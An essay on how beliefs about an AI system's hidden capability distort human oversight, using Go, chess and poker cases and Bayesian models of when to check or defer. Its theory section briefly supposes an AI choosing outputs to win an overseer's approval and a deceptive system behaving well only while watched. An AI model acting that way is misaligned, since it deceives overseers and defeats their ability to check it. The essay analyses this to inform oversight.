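# How beliefs about hidden AI capability distort human oversight: evidence from chess, Go and beyond

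## Judging a machine that plays better than its judges

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person supervises a system, usually with the power to change what it does. This is harder when the system is better at the task than its supervisor, because some of its outputs will make no sense to that person. The supervisor's judgment then depends on their belief about hidden capability, meaning their estimate of what the system can do beyond what they can see or verify. Chess and Go have the longest public record of people in this position. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and players and commentators have had to interpret machine moves ever since.

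On 17 July 2026 in Seoul, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, began a three-game match against KataGo, an open-source program that plays well above human level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. On move 3 of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from an odd distance. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who streams commentary, told Frank Lantz in an interview the following month that the move looked so strange that he thought the organisers had switched on "handicap mode", a setting that makes the program choose moves that rely on a weaker opponent's mistakes. According to Morse, Shin drew much the same conclusion, expected moves designed to exploit him and played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight he could not win. Shin resigned after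 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*), but won the other two games.

Handicap mode was off, and Morse still has no good explanation for the move. Shin might have lost anyway, and Morse was retelling Shin's interview from memory, so the case proves little about what decided the game. But it does show two strong players explaining the same odd move with a false belief about the machine.

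A commentator in Morse's seat could read such a move as a mistake, as better than a human would have found, or as aimed at this particular opponent's weaknesses, and all three happen. When Shin annotated his own world championship games for the Korean channel Baduk TV, he sometimes dismissed KataGo's recommendation as an error and gave the move he thought correct. Morse once studied a game KataGo had played against itself and decided that it had overlooked a tesuji, a clever tactical stroke, about fifty moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the program's records and found that KataGo's search had found the tesuji long before. The program had played into it because that line was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

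Morse described how the developers produced moves aimed at an opponent. They had a copy of KataGo with many playouts (steps of lookahead) play against a copy with few, and the first copy learned aggressive moves that succeed only because the other side cannot work out the reply. Such a move may lose points against perfect play and still be the best practical choice against that opponent, so anyone who calls it a mistake has to say which standard they are using. Lantz compared it to poker, where perfect play against a drunk tourist does not win as much money as possible.

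The commentator can be wrong with either reading. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, as when the commentator praises a blunder as deep and viewers copy it. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the system when it is right, as Morse would have done if he had published his verdict on the tesuji without checking.

### Trust, reliance and the single case

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or check what an AI system produces, such as a lawyer who signs a court filing that a chatbot drafted. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) analyses the New York courts' model rule on such filings, under which the signer should review the text carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

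An output is an opaque move when the observer cannot judge its merit by their own understanding at the time, so opacity depends on the observer and the moment. The famous example is AlphaGo's "move 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016. A smaller example comes from the forum thread *Surprising Tesuji from Onishi Ryuhei*, where a poster ran two networks on the same position. KataGo's own network rated the move as natural without any lookahead, while a second network, which predicts what human professionals would play, rated it highly unusual, even though a human had played it.

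Deference means accepting an output because of its source instead of judging its content. Morse sees it in weaker amateurs, who since the arrival of AI have become far too confident that a move is right if KataGo agrees. Strong players can defer too. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an account of the second game in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, a human who sees an AI start a fight or leave an unsettled group of stones undefended can be almost certain that the AI has an answer ready, and this affects both state of mind and strategy.

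Suspicion is the opposite response, in which the observer reads an output as a sign of error, cheating or hostile intent. During the second game, people at home ran KataGo with far more computation than the match version had and got different moves. Some of them found this suspicious, though the extra computation was enough to explain the difference. People also suspect human players, since cheating with engines (programs that play or analyse a game) is common online. One rough check is the concordance rate, the share of a player's moves that match an engine's first choice.

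Trust, which is an attitude towards a tool, is easily confused with reliance, which is going along with its output. Williams takes this distinction from the study of cockpits and control rooms. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as a general impression and reliance as case-by-case behaviour. Either can occur without the other. A clerk with a deadline and no other tool may have to use a system they distrust. Shin presumably thinks highly of KataGo, but he overruled it in his commentaries.

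Calibration is the match between how far people trust outputs of a given kind and how often such outputs are right. Suppose a student expects KataGo's opening moves to hold up under deeper analysis 95 times in 100, and they do. She is well calibrated about openings, but she trusts the program too much if she also expects 95 in sprawling fights, where the true figure might be 80. The figures are invented, but *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street about training KataGo, does name large-scale fights and unusual shapes as two weaknesses of modern Go programs. Lee and See, whose work on trust in automation supplies much of this vocabulary, called trust that varies by function "specific". They also wanted trust to have good "resolution", which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains as the degree to which trust changes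 when the system's ability does. If an observer's trust in a program stays the same after a major upgrade, that trust has low resolution.

A user can know exactly how often an engine errs and still not know whether a particular move is wrong. If an engine is right in 980 of 1,000 positions and she believes exactly that, her trust is perfectly calibrated. She will still accept 20 bad moves if she always follows the engine. The 2 percent is a base rate, the frequency of errors before anyone looks at the particular case, so she cannot use it to identify which 20 moves to refuse.

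Williams measures appropriate reliance by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Our user scores 100 percent on the first and zero on the second. Counting how often people agree with the machine would not show this. Yet *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used such counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. A study that measures the two rates separately needs ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system and the overseer.

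Still, always following an engine that is right 98 percent of the time may be the best policy for someone who cannot tell the 20 bad recommendations from the rest. Raees and Papangelis would still call this mere compliance, because their definition of appropriate reliance requires the person to be able to tell good advice from bad. In practice, that ability depends on what the engine gives the person to judge its advice by.

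### How an engine picks a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10<sup>360</sup> possible games, too many for any program to check. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* describes how AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee, limited its search with two neural networks. A policy network reduces the breadth of the search by selecting a few promising moves, and a value network reduces the depth by estimating the chance of winning from a position without playing the game to the end. KataGo combines the two in one network with two outputs, a "policy head" and a "value head".

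Between proposal and decision comes the search. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, explains, the program grows a tree of possible continuations by repeated playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and works down the tree, choosing at every step the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + k\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(c)}$$

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions the search has explored so far after that move. P(c) is the probability the policy head initially gave the move, N(c) is the number of playouts that have already taken it, N is the total across all the moves available there, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. When a playout passes the edge of the tree, it adds one new position, the value head scores it, and the score updates the averages for the moves that led there. Older programs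 ran many rollouts from that position, finishing the game with quick, partly random moves to see which first move won more often. KataGo uses the value head's estimate instead.

The second term of the formula is large for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search gradually relies less on the network's initial probabilities and more on the results of its playouts. The engine normally plays the move with the most playouts. The search may never try a move with a very low initial probability, which is one way a strong engine can miss a good move. In training, KataGo adds random noise to the initial probabilities so that the search also tries unexpected moves.

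Chess engines differ in how much they rely on search and how much on a neural network. Leela Chess Zero works much like KataGo, while Stockfish searches far more positions and uses a small network only to score them.

A Go engine's score is either a probability of winning or a margin in points. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin. In Scientific American's example, it would choose a 90 percent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 percent chance of winning by fifty. It therefore played moves that looked "slack" to humans because they seemed to give points away for nothing. KataGo also estimates the final margin and uses that estimate when choosing moves, so it mostly avoids such play. Players took to KataGo partly because strong humans also judge a position by counting points.

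The two scores can favour different players. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that a player may have a positive average score and less than a 50 percent chance of winning. If Black wins four games in ten from some position by 20 points and loses the other six by 5, the average is 5 points in Black's favour, but the win rate is 40 percent. Even when the expected margin stays small and constant, the win rate drifts towards one extreme as the game goes on, because fewer moves remain that could overturn the margin. A viewer who sees the win rate swing sharply late in a game may be looking at an error of less than a point, and a commentator who counts only territory may call a safe move a mistake.

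The engine can show which moves it considered, how many playouts each received, and the line of play it expects, but none of this gives a reason that a person could check. A person can follow the expected line move by move, but it ends in another number from the value head, which the engine can't explain. Morse described KataGo's judgment as "vibes". The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had written its evaluation rules by hand and could look them up. AlphaGo and its successors store the equivalent knowledge in the network's weights, in a form nobody can read.

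Morse also thinks, contrary to the usual view of computers, that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games. Shin could read out two quite different continuations and see himself ahead by seven or eight points in both, but he had no way to decide between them. If Morse is right, the part of the machine's work that a top professional can verify is its calculation, which is where he needs the least help.

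A person can still experiment. Morse forms a theory, tries his move on KataGo expecting half a point more, gets minus three, and then thinks about why. This teaches him a good deal, but the evaluation comes from the same network he is testing, so any blind spot in the network will also affect the evaluation.

### What games can and cannot stand in for

The result of a game arrives within hours and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. Anyone can set up the position again and run a stronger search on it, as the home viewers did. A program's strength is also measurable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and that KataGo's policy network is competitive with top professionals even without search. So when someone misjudges a KataGo move, others can often establish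 afterwards that they made an error and what kind it was.

In law, by contrast, Williams finds no body of evidence on how often AI tools fail, how badly, or how likely a reviewer is to notice. Some failures leave no trace in the output. If a draft omits the controlling precedent, a reviewer can discover the omission only by redoing the research.

The final score of a Go game is certain, but nobody has solved Go, so the verdict on a single move usually comes from a longer search by the same kind of engine. Morse guesses that KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play. That leaves room for moves that every available judge gets wrong.

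The larger difficulty is that neither commentators nor opponents are in a position to oversee the machine effectively. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the causal power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They explicitly exclude a "mere observer", which is what a commentator is. An opponent can answer a move but cannot veto it, and wants the machine to lose, an intention that does not fit the role of overseer.

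A commentator also risks little by misjudging a move. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists effort, the consequences of delay, the harm a wrong intervention could do, and the overseer's willingness to take responsibility among the factors that shape a real intervention. Morse could misread move 3 on a stream and be no worse off, but a hospital or court that stops a sound system, or lets an unsound one run, has to live with the result. Game evidence is therefore strongest on how people interpret what they cannot follow, and much weaker on whether they would act on that interpretation with something at stake. Go's closest equivalent to an overseer is the player using KataGo at home, who must decide whether to adopt its recommendation but has nothing to approve or shut down.

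## Theory: what a surprising move should tell an observer

Suppose KataGo recommends a move that looks odd to a player at home. Whether she should distrust it depends on how often bad moves look odd to her, how often good moves do, and how often KataGo recommends bad moves. The last factor is easy to forget when she is looking at a strange move.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these quantities. Let *e* be the engine's error rate, *b* the share of bad moves that look odd to her, and *g* the share of good moves that look odd to her. The chance that an odd move is bad is then

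$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{odd})=\frac{e\,b}{e\,b+(1-e)\,g}$$

Suppose an expert watching an engine finds 60 percent of its bad moves odd and 5 percent of its good ones, and that 2 percent of its moves are bad. (These figures are made up to show the reasoning.) Out of 1,000 moves, 20 are bad, and 12 of those look odd to her. The other 980 are good, and 49 of those look odd. She therefore sees 61 odd moves, of which about 20 percent are bad. Although a bad move is twelve times as likely as a good one to look odd to her, most of the odd moves are good because the engine makes so many more good moves than bad ones.

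Eight bad moves look perfectly natural to her, and she will miss them if she only ever questions the odd ones.

Suppose two people are equally skilled at judging moves but hold different beliefs about the engine. An admirer who thinks it errs on 0.2 percent of moves should put the chance that an odd move is bad at about 2 percent. A doubter who thinks it errs on 20 percent should put it at 75 percent. Both apply the formula correctly to the same move, but the admirer concludes that it is probably deep and the doubter that it is probably a blunder, solely because they hold different beliefs about the engine's hidden capability.

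### When a check is worth its cost

The player can wave the move through, check it, or override it with a move of her own. Suppose that letting a bad move through costs her 10 units, throwing away a good one costs 3, and a check costs 1 and always finds the truth. Suppose too that her own move is a safe replacement for a bad one. Her expected cost for each choice then depends on what she believes:

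| Believed error rate | Chance that an odd move is bad | Wave through | Check | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.2 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 2% | 20% | 2.0 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 75% | 7.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The admirer accepts the move, the doubter overrides it, and only the player with the correct belief checks it. If the true error rate is 2 percent, the middle row gives each player's average loss. Each time a move looks odd, the admirer and the doubter each lose about twice as much as they would by checking, or more.

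In general, checking is the best choice when the chance that the move is bad lies between *c*/*L* and 1 − *c*/*G*, where *c* is the loss from checking, *L* the loss from a bad move and *G* the loss from discarding a good one. Here that range is 10 to 67 percent. Anyone who puts the engine's error rate between about 0.9 and 14 percent will therefore check, so a rough estimate of that rate is good enough. If *c* were half as large, the range of error rates would be about 0.4 to 29 percent, and even the doubter would check.

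A poor check can have no net benefit, however. If it catches only half of the bad moves, the player with the correct belief loses 1 unit on the check and, on average, another 1 on the bad moves it misses. She would lose just as much by accepting every move without checking. A longer search by the same network, with the same blind spots, may be this kind of check.

### Moves chosen to exploit the observer

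An opponent must also consider that the move may be a trap, like the handicap moves that work only if a weaker opponent misses the reply. Suppose he believes that 10 percent of the engine's moves are traps and 2 percent are plain mistakes, and that half of all traps look odd to him. In 1,000 moves he expects to see 50 odd traps, 12 odd mistakes and 44 odd but sound moves. The chance that an odd move is a trap is 47 percent, and the chance that it is a mistake drops from 20 percent to 11 percent.

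This matters because a trap and a mistake call for different replies. Say his options are worth the following, in points:

| Reply | If the move is a mistake | If it is sound | If it is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack it | +10 | −4 | −12 |
| Answer normally | +2 | 0 | −5 |
| Play safe | 0 | −2 | 0 |

If he rules out traps and believes in the 2 percent error rate, a normal answer is best and gains him 0.4 points on average. If he rules out traps but thinks the engine errs on 20 percent of its moves, he should attack. If he believes in the traps, he should play safe and lose 0.8 points on average, because he would lose 6.2 by attacking. When there are no traps, he loses 2 points through this caution each time a move looks odd. Morse's account of Shin after move 3 describes this kind of loss.

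An overseer is supposed to be on the same side as the machine, but she faces a worse version of the problem, because the machine may choose an output to win her approval. Such outputs would tend to look natural. If only 1 percent of them look odd to her, compared with 5 percent of sound outputs, then an odd look is evidence against manipulation, and if she checks only the outputs that look odd, she will miss 99 percent of the manipulative ones.

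### The error rate for this kind of position

A player who knows an engine's average error rate exactly can still misjudge its odd moves. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 positions are routine and the engine errs in 1 percent of them, while the other 100 are complicated fights and it errs in 11 percent. That makes 20 errors, the same 2 percent as before. If good and bad moves each look odd to the player as often as before, she should now think an odd move is bad with a probability of 11 percent in a routine position and 60 percent in a fight. If she instead used the 20 percent that follows from the average in both, she would check routine moves that are barely worth checking and be far too relaxed about the fights.

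She may also judge moves less accurately in fights. If 20 percent of good moves look odd to her there, because everything in a big fight looks odd, the 60 percent falls to 27. So she needs to know how well she judges this kind of position, as well as how good the engine is.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the same rule for human advisers. In his example, two friends are equally good judges, but one can't think straight in hot weather. If they disagree on a hot day, the other should go by what she previously thought of his judgment in the heat rather than by his overall record.

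Elga also applies this rule to answers that seem absurd. Two friends split a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first is right to trust her own answer, because before doing the sum she would have expected to be right whenever her friend's answer struck her as insane. But if each finds the other's answer insane, and in past cases like this each has had to back down about half the time, neither should think their own answer is more likely to be right. Similarly, a Go player who is sure the engine is wrong should consider how often it has turned out to be wrong when she was this sure before.

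### Beliefs that protect themselves

To answer that question she needs outcomes, and a belief about the machine can keep her from getting them. Suppose the admirer credits every odd move as depth and counts it as a success, while the doubter counts every odd move as an error or a trick. Each starts with a belief worth forty remembered cases: the admirer thinks 1 odd move in 40 was bad, the doubter 30 in 40. Each new odd move adds a case to the tally, and the running share is their new estimate. (Bayes' rule gives this same result when the starting belief has a standard form, the beta distribution.) In truth, 2 odd moves in every 10 are bad. The table compares what happens when they classify the moves by their beliefs with what happens when somebody tells them the true outcomes:

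| Odd moves seen | Admirer, own verdicts | Admirer, true outcomes | Doubter, own verdicts | Doubter, true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 2% | 6% | 80% | 64% |
| 40 | 1.3% | 11% | 88% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 15% | 93% | 36% |

After a hundred identical moves, the two observers disagree more than when they started, and each feels that experience better supports their view. If they also see outcomes, their views converge, though slowly.

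But their beliefs also determine whether they look for outcomes. At the costs given above, the admirer accepts odd moves and the doubter overrides them, both without checking. The admirer is more likely to learn that a move was bad, because the moves she accepts are played and an opponent may punish the bad ones. The doubter never sees what would have happened after a move he rejected. Yet ten true outcomes would lower his estimate to 64 percent, below the point at which he would start checking for himself, while the admirer would need more than thirty to start checking.

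Elga calls something similar to this "bootstrapping". Two friends judge a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts without learning which horses won. If one of them assumes in each disagreement that he is probably right, he will end up very confident that he is the better judge, with no evidence except that they disagreed. Elga thinks this is absurd even if that friend really is the better judge. A commentator makes the same mistake if he counts every disagreement with an engine as the engine's error, or every one as his own.

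Good results should reduce an observer's suspicion only if he expects a hostile system to produce them less often than an honest one. Suppose he thinks a system is equally likely to be hostile or honest, and expects good results 98 percent of the time from an honest system and 50 percent from a hostile one. Ten good results in a row should lower his estimate of the chance that it is hostile to about 0.1 percent. But if he thinks a hostile system would perform just as well until it mattered, good results are equally likely either way, and no number of them should change his estimate.

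He could be right, since a capable deceiver would behave well while people were watching. In that case, he shouldn't expect past results to settle the question, and he needs a test on which a hostile system would behave differently from an honest one. Checking the match settings would have settled Shin's worry about handicap mode.

### Should a better judge's verdict replace one's own?

Philosophers have argued over a similar problem between people. If I recognise that someone is a much better judge of a subject than I am, what should I do with my own reasons? Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about political authority, thought I should set them aside. Linda Zagzebski extended his view to belief in general. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out their main argument, which concerns track records, before attacking it. In outline it runs:

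1. In some range of cases, I am wrong more often than the authority.
2. Suppose I make up my own mind first and then give the authority's verdict some extra weight. Where this brings me round to its view, I am wrong as often as it is.
3. Where I still go against it, I am wrong as often as I was before, which is more often than the authority.
4. So I will match the authority's record only if I let its verdict replace my own judgment altogether.

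Zagzebski calls the authority's verdict a "preemptive" reason. I still have my other reasons, but I stop weighing them, as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how late she is. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and subjects predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so on average they are right only 62.5 percent of the time.

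Lackey replies that the humans could do as well as the rats without discarding any reasons, if they gave the evidence for green enough weight that it always outweighed the rest. She also thinks some policies would work better than complete deference, such as following the authority except when its verdict is highly doubtful.

Her second reply addresses the third premise, and the Go example shows when it succeeds. The cases in which I still disagree after giving the authority's view proper weight aren't a random sample, so my error rate in them may be quite different from my usual one. If our expert overrides all 61 odd moves, she rejects 12 bad moves and 49 good ones, and Raz is right that she should have deferred. But suppose she has a stronger reaction, that a move is absurd, to 10 percent of bad moves and only 0.1 percent of good ones. In 1,000 moves she will find about two bad moves and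 one good one absurd. If she overrides only those, she does better than the engine alone. Lackey's policy therefore works only for an observer whose strong doubts distinguish bad moves from good ones that well.

The two sides also disagree about verdicts that seem outrageous. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says the patient may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can only notice that the advice is outrageous by weighing it against everything else she knows about pills, which Zagzebski rules out. Lackey adds that someone who loses faith in an authority after relying on it for years will have gathered hardly any evidence of her own.

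In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives what he considers a better argument for replacement. A layperson who adds her own evidence on the subject to the expert's verdict will reach a conclusion at least slightly different from the expert's. But the expert has most likely already considered that evidence and weighed it more competently, so the layperson will be counting it twice or weighing it badly, and departing from the expert's view is probably irrational. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where she has no reason to think that she knows something relevant that the expert doesn't, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

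A Go player can sometimes check whether these limits apply. If the engine's search never examined her move, she has an idea the engine hasn't taken into account. Morse's tesuji was not such an idea, because KataGo's search had already found it. If two moves are equally good, the engine's choice of one is no evidence against the other.

Grundmann thinks the patient can reasonably refuse the 4,000 pills, but only for reasons from outside medicine. She can reason that she would have heard if doctors ever prescribed such doses, so her doctor is probably at odds with the profession. Grundmann accepts that if she lived in an isolated community and could not know this, it could be rational to believe the doctor.

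Grundmann doesn't trust the feeling of absurdity, because true expert claims often produce it. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host then opens another door that he knows has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet Grundmann cites studies in which about 85 percent of people don't switch.

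His main comparison is with a person looking at objects that seem red. Once she learns that a red lamp is shining on them, how red they look is no longer evidence that they are red. He argues that the strength of a layperson's doubts is likewise no evidence against an expert. But the lamp has this effect because white and red objects look the same under it. Our expert's doubts are still evidence, because bad moves look odd to her twelve times as often as good ones, even though she and the engine see the same board. A beginner who finds half of all strong players' moves odd, good and bad alike, should ignore his doubts. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much more often bad moves look odd to the observer than good ones, which could be measured.

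Other objections concern the idea of replacement itself. *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) argues that authority over belief is too different from political authority for Raz's reasoning to carry over. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) points to cases where the layperson already agrees with the authority and it seems strange for her to give up her own good reasons for the same conclusion. Grundmann answers that she may have been right by luck, so the expert's verdict is still the safer basis for her belief.

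Elga allows complete deference in principle and defines it precisely. I treat a forecaster as an "expert" if I give rain a 60 percent chance on learning that she does. If I have been secretly seeding the clouds, I should instead treat her as a "guru" and believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. A Go player who knows that her opponent is nearly out of time likewise has information that an engine evaluating only the board lacks.

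But Elga thinks that real advisers rarely deserve complete deference of either sort. If the forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser shouldn't get absolute trust, because we can't be certain of our ability to pick good advisers.

### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

Zagzebski's theory doesn't require an authority to be a person, which leaves room for a program to be one. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, even an object or a strategy can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) nevertheless denies that AI systems can be experts, however accurate they are, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. It does allow that a person who has properly made such a system part of her own thinking can form a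 hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to another critic, Boisseau, that objections of this type miss the point of comparing AI with human experts. They argue that the comparison was meant only to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require it to be an expert. They also see no reason why something can't be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

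Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues in reply to the philosopher Rico Hauswald that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility for what they produce. This is a good reason for a lawyer not to blame the chatbot for a bad filing, but it has less bearing on what she should believe. Nobody can hold KataGo responsible for a move either, and a player who follows its opening advice will still usually be right.

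Lange (2025) comes closest to a working rule in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He accepts that some AI systems could qualify as authorities because he puts reliability ahead of beliefs and intentions. But he rejects fully replacing one's own reasoning with a system's judgment, and thinks the usual objections to doing so are stronger for AI. An opaque system with an excellent record encourages users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is also left with no reasons at all.

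A Go engine is a partial exception because it shows how many playouts it gave each move, and a nearly even split between two moves is a visible sign of uncertainty.

Lange's rule is to defer to a recognised authority by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. Grundmann could accept most of this, because his conditions already exempt evidence that the expert lacks, and he lets a layperson cite disagreement among experts.

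The test about validated areas is the philosophical version of using the error rate for this kind of position. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* similarly distinguishes recognising a human expert from recognising which of her judgments carry authority.

Lange thinks that few current systems meet the requirements, which include sustained accuracy in their area and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. A narrow medical imaging system that has passed rigorous clinical validation comes close. Chatbots are harder to assess. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. A Go player can at least collect a few hundred odd moves, run a deeper search on each, and estimate how often they were bad. Someone who asks a chatbot about both tax law and a rash would need a separate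 estimate for each subject, and usually has neither.

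## Case reports from chess and poker: misplaced awe and suspicion of cheating

When Garry Kasparov began his rematch against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in New York on 3 May 1997, he could judge it by the six games of their first match, which he had won 4–2 in February 1996. But IBM had since doubled the machine's speed, to about 200 million positions a second according to The Conversation, so his knowledge of its errors was out of date.

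### Two games against Deep Blue

Kasparov won the first game. He already had two pawns close to promotion when Deep Blue moved its rook to d1 on move 44. He advanced one of the pawns a square, and the game ended. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, later told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program had been calculating how to prolong a lost game when it suddenly switched to a different and very bad move. He attributed the switch to a bug that made the program play at random. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's official website, calls the move an alleged "fail-safe" for when the program could not select a better move.

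Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. Nate Silver, who interviewed Campbell for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), wrote that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence.

In the second game, a day later, Kasparov offered a pawn as bait, expecting a computer to take it. Deep Blue declined it and tightened its grip on the position. Kasparov called its play "human-like", and the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan told Wired in 2001 that it was "an incredibly refined move". Some of this refinement had an ordinary source. According to The Conversation, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who trained with the IBM team, had shown them that it can help to line up rooks behind a pawn and choose later when to open the file, and the programmers wrote this into the code. The game score, reproduced in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus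 Deep Blue 1997*, fits that description. Deep Blue had both rooks lined up behind its a-pawn by move 25 and opened the file on move 36.

Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. The next morning his friends told him that he could have played his queen to e3 and forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other king cannot escape. Deep Blue had allowed this one move earlier by stepping to the wrong square with its king. (The Chessprogramming wiki is more cautious and calls the final position "possibly drawn".)

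Kasparov accused IBM of using human help during play. IBM denied it, saying its staff had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. Kasparov asked for a rematch and for the machine's logs. IBM refused the rematch, retired Deep Blue and released the logs only afterwards, which prolonged the suspicion. People who studied the logs found that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), written with his aide Mig Greengard, Kasparov concluded that IBM had not cheated.

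The next three games were draws, and Kasparov lost the sixth in 19 moves. His explanation of that loss also involves a false belief about the machine, but a different one. On move 7 he pushed a pawn, allowing a knight sacrifice that he knew was strong. He expected the knight to retreat because he thought a computer would not give up a piece for a pawn unless it could calculate a concrete gain. Deep Blue took the pawn at once, because its team had put the sacrifice in its opening library. Kasparov may well have been right about what the machine could work out for itself, but he wrongly assumed that it would have to work out this move.

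### Did the bug beat Kasparov?

Silver's story joins the two mistakes that Deep Blue made on move 44. In the first game a bug produces a bad move, Kasparov sees depth in it, and a day later he is too much in awe of the machine to look for the draw. The links in this chain have very different support:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue played rook to d1 and lost at once | The game score |
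| A bug caused the move | Campbell, who helped design the machine |
| Kasparov's team spent the night on it | Campbell, who heard this from others |
| Kasparov took the move for depth | Silver's book |
| Kasparov resigned when he could probably have drawn | The game score and later analysis |
| He assumed that the computer would not have allowed a draw | Campbell's theory, and Greengard speaking for Kasparov |
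| The bug put that assumption in his head | Silver and Campbell's inference |

Campbell offered the last link only as "my theory" and added that he did not know whether it was true. Kasparov told Foo, through Greengard, that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had not affected his later play. Kasparov had a reputation to protect, and Greengard was also his publicist, but Greengard did not deny that Kasparov had overrated the machine. By Greengard's account, the change came during the second game, when Deep Blue refused the bait and Kasparov no longer knew what he was facing. Against a human, Kasparov would have tried for the draw in case his opponent had made a mistake. He gave the computer the benefit of the doubt because, in Greengard's words, "How could something play like God, then play like an idiot".

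Greengard's version fits the games better. A player in awe of the machine after the first game would hardly have set a trap the next day that relied on it playing like an ordinary computer. Kasparov also didn't collapse afterwards, as he should have if the story were right. He drew three games in a row, and *Man vs Machine* suggests that he may have missed a win in one of them because he was short of time and that he looked like winning another. Still, nothing in the record rules out that the bug made him readier to believe in the machine once it avoided the trap.

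The bug occurred in the first game, and according to The Conversation the team had fixed it before the second. But popular retellings often merge the two games. TIME suggests that the surprising move that made Kasparov suspect cheating may have been chosen at random, and Finley, in Wired, attributes the refined move of the second game to the bug. The merged story makes Kasparov look foolish for admiring a random move, when the move he is known to have admired was good.

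Kasparov's awe and suspicion both arose because Deep Blue's best moves did not fit his firm idea of how computers play. He could conclude that the machine was far stronger than he had thought, or that a person was helping it. He seems to have believed both within a day or so.

### A poker program that seemed to see the cards

In January 2017 four professional poker players, Dong Kim, Jimmy Chou, Daniel McAulay and Jason Les, began a 20-day match against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two hidden cards, share up to five face-up cards and can bet any amount they have. The chips were play money, but the professionals split $200,000 according to their results. Kim and Les had reason to be confident. *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that they and two others had soundly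 beaten a previous program, Claudico, two years before.

Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands over the 120,000-hand match, its co-creator Noam Brown told Communications of the ACM. The big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, was $100, so the total margin was about $1.76 million. In a question session archived by The Winnower (2017), the program's builders gave a p-value of 0.0002, meaning a program no better than the professionals would do this well by luck about once in 5,000 matches.

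Halfway through, Kim told Wired that he felt as if he were playing against a cheat, "like it could see my cards". Nautilus quotes the rest of his remark, that he was not accusing the program of anything and that it was just that good.

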